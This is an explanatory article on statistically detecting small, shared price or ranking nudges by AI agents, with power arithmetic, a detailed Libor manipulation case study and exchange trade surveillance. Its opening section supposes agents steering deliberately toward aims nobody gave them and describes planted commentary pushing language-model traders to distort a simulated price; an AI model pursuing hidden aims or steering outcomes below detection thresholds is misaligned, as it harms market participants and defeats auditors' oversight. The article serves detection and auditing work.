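# Statistical detection of small distributed steering by AI agents in markets and rankings

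## Small shared nudges and the arithmetic of finding them

Detecting distributed steering means working out, from records of prices, rankings or recommendations, whether many automated agents are pushing outcomes toward one result by amounts too small to notice individually. An AI agent here is a program that takes a general instruction (buy running shoes, price this stock of tyres) and makes the individual decisions itself, usually by running a large language model. Regulators, exchanges and platforms have looked for small joint distortions for decades, but agents change both the number of decisions and how similar the decision-makers are, since thousands of agents can run on copies of one model.

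Suppose a thousand shopping or pricing agents work in one market, and each shifts its price by 0.1% in the same direction. On a $50 item, that is five cents. Without this steering, prices for the same item might still vary by 5%, or $2.50, from one decision to the next because of stock levels, delivery times and chance. Nobody could detect the five-cent shift in a single sale, but over a billion dollars of trade, such shifts add up to a million dollars.

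Steering is the systematic push, intended or not, and a nudge is one agent's part of it in a single decision, such as five cents. The nudges' shared direction matters more than their size. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop for people and sometimes choose badly. If the market is large, and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. If the agents lean toward certain marketplaces, or a third party manipulates their choices, prices may no longer do so.

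### Where a shared push can come from

Steering can have four origins. Agents can steer deliberately, pursuing an aim nobody gave them; Hadfield and Koh point out that developers build agents to optimise something but cannot be sure what the agents are optimising. A company can instruct its agents to favour its own goods or to keep prices up. An outsider can cause steering by shaping what the agents read. Steering can also be a by-product of many agents sharing one model and therefore the same quirks, such as a tendency to favour familiar brands.

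Planting is the least familiar of these, but some evidence suggests how it might work. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market for a single asset and gave every language-model trader the same eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the price strayed from true value five to seven times as far as in a market of random traders. That distortion is large, but the same commentary moved every agent in the same direction, and milder commentary could do so less noticeably.

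Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) examined listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, and found that after AI agents came into wide use, the listings contained more information that a machine could use to choose between products. This claim is about the distribution of listings as a whole, not any particular seller's motives. Some of the trend might come from sellers who simply started writing clearer descriptions or had a chatbot write them.

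A 0.1% price shift can look identical in the data whichever of the four origins caused it. Telling the origins apart mostly requires other evidence, such as instructions, logs, training records, or an experiment that changes one input and keeps the rest the same.

### Baselines, residuals and where steering can show

Every test starts from a baseline, meaning what prices, rankings or recommendations would have been without the steering. Nobody can observe the baseline for the decisions under suspicion, so an auditor has to estimate it from an earlier period, a comparable market, a group of cases the agents never touched, or a model of how an honest agent would behave.

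The residual is what the agent did minus what the model of honest behaviour predicts. Ross and colleagues calculate it for their simulated traders. If the fair-value signal is $120 and the price is $100, an honest trader has a reason to buy, and a regression estimates how much of the agent's buying is associated with that $20 gap. Everything the gap does not explain goes into the residual, including responses to recent trends, cash limits and market stories. Any nudge would have to be in the residual too, but a large residual is not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

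Steering can show up in residuals as a level shift, as an alignment with somebody's interest, or as dependence between agents. A level shift is a change in the average, such as when the thousand agents' prices sit 0.1% above the baseline round after round. An interest test checks whether the residuals tend to go in the direction that benefits some party. If agents push prices up on days when a certain trader is selling and down on days when the same trader is buying, the average residual can be exactly zero even though the trader benefits every day. Multiplying each residual by +1 or −1 according to the trader's interest that day turns the steering into a level shift. Dependence means that different agents' residuals move together, and it is usually measured by correlation. It can reveal a push that changes direction from round to round for reasons the auditor does not know.

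A correlation test misses a constant upward nudge, because calculating a correlation subtracts each agent's own average first. A level-shift test can detect one, but only if the baseline comes from somewhere other than the suspected agent's own record. Ross and colleagues fit a separate regression, including a constant term, to each model's own actions, which suits their purpose of measuring correlation. If an auditor did the same to look for a level shift, the constant term would absorb a steady 0.1% nudge, and the auditor would mistake it for the agent's normal behaviour.

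### How many decisions it takes

A test can fail by flagging an honest agent or by missing a steering one. The false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that the test flags. Power is the chance that it flags steering of a given size. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) lists a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 80% among the conventional choices for clinical research. An auditor who adopts these values accepts flagging one honest agent in twenty and missing one steering agent in five.

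If an agent makes n independent decisions whose residuals have standard deviation σ, the average residual has a standard deviation of σ/√n, called its standard error. An auditor who suspects an upward push flags the agent if the average residual exceeds z_a standard errors, where z_a is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability a. For a 5% false-positive rate, z_a is 1.645.

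Now let the agent push by δ. Its average residual scatters around δ instead of zero. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, δ has to lie another z_b = 0.842 standard errors above it. So δ = (z_a + z_b)σ/√n, and solving for n gives

n = (z_a + z_b)²σ²/δ²

In the pricing example, σ is 5% and δ is 0.1%, a ratio of 50, which squares to 2,500. The constant (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18, so one agent must make about 6.18 × 2,500 ≈ 15,500 decisions before the test has an 80% chance of catching the nudge. At ten prices a day, that takes more than four years.

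The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample, as Hickey and colleagues note. A nudge of 0.05% would therefore need about 62,000 decisions. The formula also assumes that the baseline is known. If the auditor has to estimate it from an equally noisy set of honest decisions, the variance of the difference doubles, and the requirement for the original nudge becomes about 30,900 decisions in each group. The textbook chapter *Effect Size, Power, and Sample Size Selection* supports the constant 6.18. For the same error rates and a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, it gives 309 per group, which equals 2 × 6.18/0.2².

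Rankings and recommendations often come as yes or no. The assistant named the sponsor's product or it did not. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and putting that into the two-group formula gives the version for two proportions, which Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, set out with a two-sided threshold:

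n per group = (z_a + z_b)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

If honest assistants recommend a brand in 20% of answers and steered ones in 21%, a one-sided test needs about 20,150 answers from each group to detect the difference.

Companies that run experiments on their own websites regularly deal with these numbers. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) consider a web page on which 7.19% of visitors click. To detect a 2% relative improvement, which would bring the rate to about 7.33%, they need 516,325 users for each version of the page. They then compared square and rounded buttons on SeaWorld Orlando's website, where the site controlled which version each visitor saw. With about 2.9 million users, they measured a relative difference of 0.16%, which they could not distinguish from zero because chance alone would produce a difference that large about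 one time in five.

Purchase data are noisier than click data. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages and found that the standard deviation of an individual customer's purchases is commonly ten times the mean. An informative experiment could easily require more than ten million person-weeks. The formula above shows why such large samples are needed. At that noise level, a 1% change in sales is a thousandth of a standard deviation, and detecting it would take 6.2 million observations even with a perfectly known baseline.

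Work on AI has the same problem, with much smaller samples. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models' shared errors pass into human forecasts, and found nothing significant. But with 179 questions, the test had only 23% power to detect an effect of the size the study observed, so the result is weak evidence against an effect that small. The paper estimates that about 500 questions would have been enough. That looks optimistic, because applying the square law to the paper's own figures gives a number nearer 1,300.

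### When the agents already move together

Pooling a thousand agents makes a small shared nudge much easier to detect if their residuals are independent. Each round supplies a thousand decisions, so 16 rounds are enough. But the residuals are unlikely to be independent, because agents read the same news and face the same shortages, and many of them may run on the same model.

Let every agent's residual have variance σ² and every pair of agents have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

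Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding agents shrinks (1 − ρ)/N toward zero but does not change ρ. Ross and colleagues call ρσ² a floor because no population size brings the variance below it.

Another way to put this is the effective number of agents, meaning how many independent agents would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives

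effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for groups of AI forecasters. The denominator was used earlier in survey research, where statisticians call it the design effect. In an example from Naqvi and colleagues, students are taught in classes of 20, and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates almost doubles the number of students a study needs.

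Even a correlation of ρ = 0.01 reduces a thousand agents to an effective 91, so the audit takes about 170 rounds instead of 16. Adding more agents can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ = 100 or shorten the audit to less than about 155 rounds.

| Correlation between agents' residuals | Effective number of 1,000 agents | Rounds needed with 1,000 agents | Rounds needed with unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|---|
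| 0 | 1,000 | 16 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 170 | 155 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,560 | 1,546 |

All rows use σ = 5%, δ = 0.1%, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. None uses a pessimistically high correlation for language models, given that Begin and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of copies of one model.

The 170 rounds contain 170,000 decisions, eleven times as many as an audit of a single agent would need. Pooling still saves calendar time. At one decision per agent per day, auditing a thousand agents takes under six months, while auditing one agent takes 42 years.

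Even the figure of 170 assumes that rounds are independent, and successive rounds seldom are. Prices set an hour apart share the same stock and the same news. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) tested AI forecasts for bias by comparing them with prediction markets, but the forecasts' seven-day windows overlapped. The study therefore collapsed its data to one figure per market, which left 65 units. That gave it 80% power only for shifts of at least 0.35 standard deviations. For the same power to detect the shift of 0.19 it observed in one model, it would have needed about 215 markets. The nudge in the pricing example is much smaller, at 0.02 standard deviations.

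An auditor can get below the floor set by shared noise if a clean comparison group is available. If 500 agents are under suspicion and another 500, known to be clean, face the same shocks, subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the shared noise, and about 62 rounds are enough to detect the steering. This method fails when every agent in the market runs the same steered model, because no clean group exists.

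### A wrong baseline stays wrong

More data eventually overcomes the random noise considered so far, but it makes an error in the baseline more likely to cause a false alarm. Suppose the auditor's model of honest pricing is 0.05% too low, half the size of the nudge, because it omits a small rise in card fees. Every honest agent then appears to overcharge by 0.05%. In the 170-round audit, the chance of flagging a thousand honest agents as a group rises from the intended 5% to about 34%. Collecting four times as much data raises it to 80%.

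An error in the other direction would hide real steering just as reliably. The nudge is only a fiftieth of the standard deviation, so an omitted influence that accounts for 0.04% of the variance in prices can match it. An analyst would normally consider a pricing model that left so little unexplained to be very good.

Randomised experiments exist largely to get around this, because random assignment gives both groups the same baseline on average, but they can still go wrong. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues describe a test by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, of a donation box with rounded corners. The estimated effect was −15%. Foundation staff found this implausibly large and contacted an outside statistician, who noticed that the two groups were unbalanced. A bug in the assignment, or in the recording of it, had made the new version's share of the data drift between 50% and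 100% during the test, when it should have stayed at 50%. A false effect of 0.1% would not have made anyone suspicious enough to check.

### Many suspects and few culprits

An auditor who tests a thousand honest agents one by one at the 5% level should expect to flag 50 of them. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. For a thousand tests, the threshold rises from 1.645 standard errors to 3.89, and the data needed per agent more than triples, from 15,500 decisions to about 56,000. If the auditor also tries a hundred possible beneficiaries for each agent, there are 100,000 tests, and each agent needs about 82,000 decisions. The data needed therefore grows much more slowly than the number of tests, and most of the increase comes with the first thousand. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* corrected for eight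 main tests, after which the shifts in bias remained significant for two of the three models but not for the third, whose shift was 0.19 standard deviations.

A strict threshold also matters for a reason that has nothing to do with how many tests anyone runs. The false-positive rate is the share of honest agents that get flagged. It is not the share of flagged agents that are honest, and when steering is rare the two are wildly different. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the second quantity from Bayes' rule. With a false-positive rate a, and a share π of cases in which nothing is going on,

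share of alarms that are false = aπ/[aπ + power × (1 − π)]

If 10 of 10,000 pricing agents steer, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate catches 8 of the 10 and flags about 500 honest agents, so more than 98% of the alarms are false. At the stricter threshold for a thousand tests, with enough extra data to keep the power at 80%, only about 6% of the alarms are false.

The figures from website experiments are less extreme, because changes that work are more common there than culprits are likely to be here. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that if 10% of a company's tested changes bring a real improvement, 22% of the apparent successes are false at 80% power, and 52.9% at 20% power. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform and estimated that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were really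 null. The study attributes this mainly to the high share of tested changes that had no effect, about 70%, and less to low power.

Such a test can still be useful as a screen for choosing whom to investigate. Many false alarms are acceptable if checking each suspect takes little effort, and investigators would be looking for eight culprits among 508 suspects rather than ten among 10,000. But a positive result would not justify a fine, because 500 of those 508 suspects are innocent.

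Too little data also makes a detected nudge look larger than it is. Suppose the auditor looks at only 10 rounds of the thousand agents, with the correlation at 0.01. The standard error is then about 0.17%, and the average has to exceed 0.27% before the test flags anything. If the test does detect the real 0.1% nudge, the estimate will be at least 2.7 times the true size, and damages based on it will be too high.

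### Knowing which way to look

The example has assumed that the auditor knows the suspected direction, which makes detection much easier. If the auditor only doesn't know whether the push is up or down, the added difficulty is small. A two-sided test puts the threshold at 1.96 standard errors and needs about 27% more data. Naqvi and colleagues treat the two-sided test as the default and want an explicit justification for anything else. This is sensible, because an auditor who picks the direction after looking at the prices doubles the false-positive rate without noticing.

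Knowing who benefits matters more when the direction of the push changes over time. Suppose the thousand agents push by 0.1% each round, up or down together, depending on which direction benefits a particular party. An auditor who knows who that party is and what it stood to gain in each round can run the interest test and needs the same 170 rounds as before. An auditor with a list of a hundred possible beneficiaries must correct for a hundred tests and needs about 470 rounds.

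An auditor with no list can only look for dependence between agents. The shared push adds δ²/σ², or 0.0004, to their correlation. If honest agents were independent, that would be visible in about 100 rounds, because nothing else would make their average swing. But honest agents have some ambient dependence. Bidders, for example, all raise their bids when the prize becomes more valuable. If the ambient correlation is 0.01, the auditor has to distinguish 0.0104 from 0.01. That takes roughly 9,600 rounds, assuming the auditor already knows the ambient correlation precisely, and in practice learning it would be the harder part.

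Not knowing which agents steer has a similar effect. If 100 of the thousand agents steer, the average nudge falls to 0.01%, and the pooled test for a constant push needs about 17,000 rounds instead of 170. If only 30 steer, the pooled test needs about 190,000 rounds, and the auditor does better to test agents one at a time.

Some methods fall between pooling all the agents and testing each one separately. Geneticists use them to look for many weak effects scattered among thousands of genes, and *Detection boundary and Higher Criticism approach for rare and weak genetic effects* (2014) describes one of them, the Higher Criticism statistic. It tests, roughly, whether a collection of p-values contains more fairly small ones than chance would produce, even if no single one stands out. It can show that some agents are steering in cases where no method could identify which ones, so a regulator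 might know that a market has a problem without knowing whom to charge. If the signals are rare and weak enough, the false-positive rate and the miss rate of even the best possible test add up to almost 1, which is barely better than tossing a coin.

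## Libor: basis-point distortions by a panel of banks

Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a family of interest rates that showed roughly what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Banks wrote it into mortgages, company loans and derivatives, and by 2012 some $300 trillion of financial contracts depended on it. It was based on a daily survey of banks, many of which stood to gain or lose from the result. From at least 2005, traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who filled in the survey to raise or lower their answers slightly, and traders at other banks made similar requests.

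Libor was manipulated by bankers, not AI agents, but the detection problem is similar. Each bank could move the rate only a little, and nobody outside the bank knew what its honest answer would have been. Libor is the best-documented case of its kind because regulators eventually obtained the traders' messages. Economists had already been testing the data for manipulation, so we can compare their results with what the traders did.

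### How a discarded answer moves the rate

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran the survey for ten currencies and fifteen loan lengths. It asked each bank on a panel at what rate it could borrow a reasonable sum from other banks just before 11 a.m. The bank did not have to base its answer on an actual loan. A calculation agent ranked the answers, discarded roughly the top quarter and bottom quarter, and averaged the rest, a method called a trimmed mean. Euribor, the euro equivalent, discarded 15% at each end and asked each bank about a hypothetical "prime bank" rather than itself.

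Trimming protects an average against one extreme submission, but a single bank can still move the rate. Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?*, illustrate this with the three-month Australian-dollar rate for 29 June 2012. Seven banks submitted 3.90, 3.99, 4.00, 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03%. Dropping the lowest and highest leaves five submissions that average 4.004%.

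If the bank at 3.90% had submitted 4.03% instead, the calculation would have discarded one of the two 4.03s at the top. At the bottom it would have discarded 3.99, which previously counted. The remaining five numbers average 4.012%, so the rate would have been 0.8 basis points higher. The result would have been the same if the bank had submitted 4.50%, even though the calculation would have discarded that number.

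More generally, if n banks submit and the calculation drops k at each end, a bank that jumps from the bottom to the top raises the rate by

(lowest number previously discarded at the top − lowest number that previously counted)/(n − 2k)

In the example, this is (4.03 − 3.99)/5, or 0.008 percentage points. The rate is harder to move when the panel is larger because the divisor is larger. The divisor is 5 for a panel of seven banks, 10 for the 18 banks in the US-dollar panel and 31 for the 43 banks behind Euribor.

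Eisl and colleagues repeated the exercise for every usable day from January 2005 to June 2012, raising the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest.

| Three-month rate | Banks on the panel, June 2012 | One bank moves it by | Two banks | Three banks | Average gap between highest and lowest submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 | 2.42 | 3.47 | 11.57 |
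| US-dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 12.38 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 15.86 |

All effects and gaps are averages in basis points, and they measure what banks could have done rather than what they did. Even half a basis point was valuable. Deutsche Bank calculated that, as of 30 September 2008, it would make or lose €68 million for each basis point of change in Libor or Euribor.

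Taking the median of the submissions would have reduced one bank's effect on dollar Libor from 0.45 to 0.27 basis points. But in the small Australian panel, three colluding banks could have moved the median by 3.82 basis points, more than they could have moved the trimmed mean. Methods that ignore outliers stop working when the outliers are nearly half the panel.

Banks could shift Libor further during the financial crisis because their true borrowing costs diverged. The average amount by which three banks could shift dollar Libor rose from 0.16 basis points before July 2007 to 2.15 afterwards. Honest submissions also varied more, which made manipulation harder for an auditor to detect.

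Eisl and colleagues thought that identifying manipulation on a particular day from the submissions alone was nearly impossible. Banks regularly changed places in the ranking. In the Australian panel, a typical bank moved about one place each day, and Deutsche Bank was below the averaged group on 21% of days and above it on 23%. A bank that jumped from the bottom to the top to help a trader looked much like a bank that had suddenly run short of cash. Telling them apart would have required the bank's internal credit and funding records.

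### What the early screens flagged

Public suspicion began when Libor shifted relative to other market prices. In May 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* compared Libor with the price of insurance against the banks' default and concluded that banks were understating their borrowing costs, presumably to look healthier than they were. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) describes a similar gap between Libor and the Eurodollar bid rate, the rate dealers offered to pay for dollar deposits held outside the United States. Until August 2007, dollar submissions were 6 to 12 basis points above the bid rate. For most of the next four years, Libor was 10 to 40 basis points below it.

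Neither comparison had a trustworthy baseline. Lending between banks without collateral had become scarce, the market for default insurance also had problems, and the crisis had disrupted many relationships between interest rates. But the suspicion was at least partly right. In November 2007, Barclays' submitters thought the correct submission for one of the dollar rates was 5.50%. They feared the publicity from being 20 basis points above the other banks, and after a call with senior managers they submitted 5.30%.

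Another kind of screen looks for unusually low variance, a standard warning sign because members of a cartel tend to keep their prices steady and close together. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and three co-authors applied such screens in August 2008 to data from January 2007 to May 2008. In *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?*, Abrantes-Metz and Metz (2012) single out two anomalies from this research: for nearly a year Libor hardly changed, and the sixteen banks submitted almost identical numbers.

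Both have a fairly ordinary explanation. In calm markets large banks face nearly the same borrowing costs, and the association published every bank's submission daily, so a submitter could safely repeat yesterday's number. Abrantes-Metz and Metz accept that unanimity could arise without cooperation. They also say that analysis of market outcomes can never be final proof of illegal behaviour.

Abrantes-Metz, Villas-Boas and Judge (2013), in *Tracking the Libor Rate*, looked for traces of human interference in the digits themselves. Benford's law describes how often each digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. For the second digit, it gives

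P(second digit = d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k = 1 to 9

so 0 should appear about 12% of the time and 9 about 8.5%. The test adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected percentages, each divided by the expected percentage. A total above 21.97 is significant at the 1% level. One-month dollar Libor scored 13.9 for 1987–2005, which is unremarkable. In six-month windows, the score began to climb in early 2006 and reached 858.5 for every window between September 2006 and July 2007. It fell back late in 2007, then rose again to 380 for the window ending in October 2008.

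The very high scores are weaker evidence of manipulation than they appear. In the windows that scored 858.5, Libor stayed between 5.3% and 5.4%, so its second digit was always 3. Under Benford's law, the second digit should be 3 on only 10.43% of days, so the 3s contribute (100 − 10.43)²/10.43, or about 769, and the nine missing digits add about 90. Any rate whose second digit stayed at 3 would get the same score, whether or not it had been manipulated.

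There was also an obvious reason for Libor to stay steady. The Federal Reserve held its target for overnight rates at 5.25% from June 2006 to September 2007, and at 2% from the end of April to early October 2008, when the score was climbing again. A second digit can run through all its values over eighteen years, but not over six months of unchanged policy. The test also treats each day as an independent draw, although interest rates barely change from one day to the next.

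Abrantes-Metz and colleagues make a better point in noting that Treasury bill rates and the actual overnight rate fluctuated while Libor did not move. That is a reason to question Libor, but Treasury bill rates also respond to demand for safe assets, which need not affect what banks charge each other.

Youle's own test comes closer to what the traders were doing. It builds on a 2010 paper with Connan Snider and starts from the incentives that the trimmed mean creates. If a bank on a sixteen-bank panel wants a lower Libor, lowering its submission helps until it drops below the fourth lowest of the other fifteen. The calculation discards submissions below that point, so going lower gains nothing and increases the risk of getting caught. A bank that can predict the cut-off will stop near it, and one that wants a higher Libor will likewise stop near the fourth highest. Manipulated submissions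 should therefore bunch around these two points.

Some honest submissions will be near the cut-offs by chance, so Youle estimates how much bunching to expect, using a statistical model of how the banks' submissions move together over time. A bank's borrowing costs may follow those of a similar bank, but they shouldn't follow those of whichever bank ranks fourth that day. The actual submissions bunched significantly more than the model predicts, even after the worst of the crisis.

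Youle argues that a bank protecting its reputation would care about its own number and not about the cut-off. This is convincing for a bank that wants to look strong, but less so for one that wants to look ordinary, as Barclays did in 2007. A submitter looking for the lowest number that wouldn't stand out might well choose one at the edge of the middle group.

The variance and digit screens flagged the right benchmark, but possibly for the wrong reason. According to their messages, the traders wanted small moves in both directions as their positions changed, which would not obviously produce an unchanging rate on which every bank agreed. The screens were still useful, since the large investigations came after the newspaper articles and the early papers.

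### An interest test based on share prices

Because the traders' requests kept changing direction, an interest test is the natural tool. Banks didn't publish how much they stood to gain from a higher or lower Libor, so *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2018) estimates it from their share prices. The data run from 2001 to 2012 and cover the one-, three- and six-month rates for the dollar, sterling, the yen and the Swiss franc. Eighteen of the twenty banks on these panels had publicly traded shares.

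The first stage is a regression for each bank and each rate, using the latest 26 weeks of data:

share return = α + β × (change in Libor) + γ × (change in the bank's own submission) + controls + error

Returns are measured in excess of a risk-free rate, and the bank's submission relative to a benchmark that banks could not manipulate. The regression controls for the stock market's return, the bank's default risk and a measure of market volatility. A positive β means that the bank's shares tend to rise with Libor, which suggests that the bank profits from a higher rate, while a negative β suggests that it profits from a lower one. Repeating the regression as the 26-week window moves forward allows the estimated exposure to change over time.

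The second stage asks whether this exposure predicts the bank's average submission in the following month:

next month's submission = a + λ × β + controls + bank effects + month effects + error

λ is the interest test. An honest bank's submissions should depend on its borrowing costs, which the controls approximate, and not on whether it would profit from a higher Libor. So λ should be zero for honest banks and positive for banks that skew their submissions to benefit their own positions. The bank effects remove any constant difference between one bank and the others, and the month effects remove whatever moves all the banks together. This prevents many false alarms, but it also hides shifts shared by all the banks, so the test would not have detected it if every bank had understated its costs by 20 basis points.

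Gandhi and colleagues found a positive and statistically significant λ. When a bank's exposure was one standard deviation higher, its submissions over the next month were 0.07 basis points higher on average. That is about 3% of the typical spread between banks' submissions, so detecting it takes several thousand independent observations, by the arithmetic of the previous section. A sample of eighteen banks and twelve rates over more than eleven years can provide that many. The effect on Libor itself was smaller still, because the rate for an 18-bank panel is the average of only ten submissions, and a bank among those ten moves it by a tenth of its own change.

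The pattern was strongest where manipulation would have been most profitable. More than half of all Libor-linked swaps and floating-rate notes used the three-month dollar rate, which had a standardised coefficient of 0.056, against 0.020 for the other eleven rates. Before 2011, the coefficient was 0.059 for the five listed banks that later paid the largest fines and a statistically insignificant 0.017 for the rest. Regulators relied largely on messages, so the fines offer a rare chance to check a statistical test against separate evidence of who was cheating.

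After 2010 the effect disappeared for both fined and unfined banks. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the investigations, which became serious around then. But only two years of data follow the break, and those years also differed from earlier ones in other ways, which the controls may not fully capture.

All of this depends on the exposure estimate, which is very noisy. It assumes that investors know roughly how Libor affects a bank's profits, that they price this in quickly, and that the last 26 weeks are a guide to the next month. Only 6% to 10% of the estimated exposures differed from zero at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce 5%. Gandhi and colleagues also compared their estimates with US regulatory filings, which were available for five banks, and found correlations of only about 0.17 to 0.24.

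Share prices also reflect the whole bank, while a request usually came from one trader with one set of positions. A trader could want Libor to rise in a week when the bank as a whole would benefit from a fall. This mismatch adds noise, which normally pushes λ toward zero, so the traders' true influence was probably larger than the estimated 0.07 basis points. An unobserved factor that affected both sides of the regression would be a more serious problem. For example, a funding problem could raise a bank's borrowing costs and also change how its shares responded to Libor. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that their bank and month effects only partly control for this.

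The paper estimates the banks' gains by subtracting λ × β from every submission and recalculating the trimmed mean, which gives Libor without the trading motive. It then converts the difference into dollars using each bank's exposure and market value. From 2001 to 2010, the five most heavily fined listed banks gained an estimated $15.39 billion in market value. Only $4.15 billion of this came from their own attempts to move Libor, and the rest came from other banks moving it in a direction that helped them. The paper puts the penalties at $7.8 billion, although the fines it lists for these five banks add up to $7.2 billion.

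On either figure, the fines exceeded what the banks gained from their own manipulation but were only about half of their total gains. The estimates contain all the noise in the exposures, so they indicate only the rough scale of the gains. Gandhi and colleagues also say that the method cannot show whether a particular bank was manipulating Libor at a given time, and that regulators would struggle to use it in real time.

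### Messages, juries and a range of honest answers

Prosecutors relied on emails, chats and telephone calls. When Barclays settled with American and British authorities in 2012, the published findings included a February 2006 message from one of its traders: "We need 3M to stay low for the next 3 sets". The trader wanted the three-month rate low for the next three daily settings and explained that this would be long enough to close a position. The message shows the direction, the dates and the motive, which Gandhi and colleagues had to infer from share prices.

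Some questions remained disputed even with messages as evidence. In 2015 a London jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, of conspiracy to defraud. He received a 14-year sentence, later cut to 11. Another jury convicted Carlo Palombo, formerly of Barclays, in 2019 over Euribor. The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025).

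Hayes did not deny asking for numbers that would help his trading. He argued that a bank's borrowing cost is usually a range, and that he had asked only for favourable numbers within it. The trial judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission could not be honest if the submitter considered trading advantage at all. The Supreme Court ruled that this was wrong. A submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not believe it, and the jury should have decided whether he did. The court added that there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes, so the judgment is not a finding that Libor was free of manipulation.

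In October 2026 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more traders. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (2026), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had found nothing to distinguish their cases from those of Hayes and Palombo. Two days later the court also quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar of Deutsche Bank, who had pleaded guilty (Harris-Davison, *Former City trader's rate rigging conviction overturned*, 2026). The Serious Fraud Office's investigation led to nine convictions in total, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025), so one remains in place.

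The judgment limits what an interest test can prove. Suppose any answer from 5.30% to 5.34% is defensible, and a bank submits 5.34% whenever its traders want a high rate and 5.30% whenever they want a low one. With enough days and a record of the traders' positions, a test would easily detect that their interests influenced the submissions. A jury could take that influence as a sign of dishonesty, but the submitter might have sincerely believed every submission. Barclays' 5.30% in November 2007 was different because its own submitters thought the answer was 5.50%.

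An AI agent that chooses among several reasonable prices or products raises the same difficulty, and its beliefs are even harder to determine. A rule against letting interests influence the choice would avoid the question of belief, since an interest test measures that influence. Gandhi and colleagues read the British Bankers' Association's rules as already forbidding banks to align submissions with their own interests. But the association could not fine anyone, and its board included representatives of the banks it was supposed to monitor.

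## Trade surveillance on exchanges, and AI traders that learn to hold back

Libor investigators had one number per bank per day, whereas regulators of a stock exchange can look up almost every order, including those cancelled before anyone accepted them. They can see who pushed a price and when, but they still have to estimate what the price would otherwise have been.

In the United States, these records go into the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers shares and listed options. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works. Exchanges and brokers report when an order starts, where it goes, and whether the trader changes it, cancels it or completes a trade. The system links these events into one history per order, and a customer code lets investigators follow the same customer across brokers and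 exchanges. In 2024 the audit trail received 154 trillion events, about ten times the yearly volume in the original plan.

Since January 2026, exchanges no longer have to collect customers' names and addresses for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), so an investigator who finds a suspicious customer code must ask the brokers whose it is. The SEC has also been cutting the trail's costs, which had reached more than four times the agency's 2016 estimate. In March 2026 it approved savings that include deleting data more than three years old, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). The deletion makes little difference to an investigation of a single afternoon's trading, but the audit in the pricing example, of one agent making ten decisions a day, needed more than four years of records, and the trail would no longer hold them all.

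The European Union relies more on exchanges and brokers to report suspicious trading. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, they must monitor orders and trades and send the national regulator a suspicious transaction and order report as soon as they reasonably suspect market abuse. The detailed rules require human analysis as well as automated alerts. Regulators also receive transaction data directly, which since 2018 has included a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision. But each firm assigns its own codes, so regulators could not tell from them that two firms use the same model.

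### From an order to an alert

Most alerts are designed to detect a known trick. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large buy orders to make demand look strong, sells at the resulting higher price, then cancels the buy orders. A simple rule might flag any customer who cancels most of their large orders on one side of the market within two seconds of trading on the other. The audit trail helps detect spoofing because it includes cancelled orders, whereas the older US system for requesting data from brokers contains only completed trades.

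Honest market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, also cancel orders all day as prices change. The surveillance team therefore sets thresholds for how large the orders must be, how quickly they are cancelled, and how often the pattern recurs before the system raises an alert. Strict thresholds keep false alarms manageable but miss small offenders. A reviewer then checks each alert against the news, the customer's usual behaviour and perhaps the trader's messages, and either closes it or passes it on.

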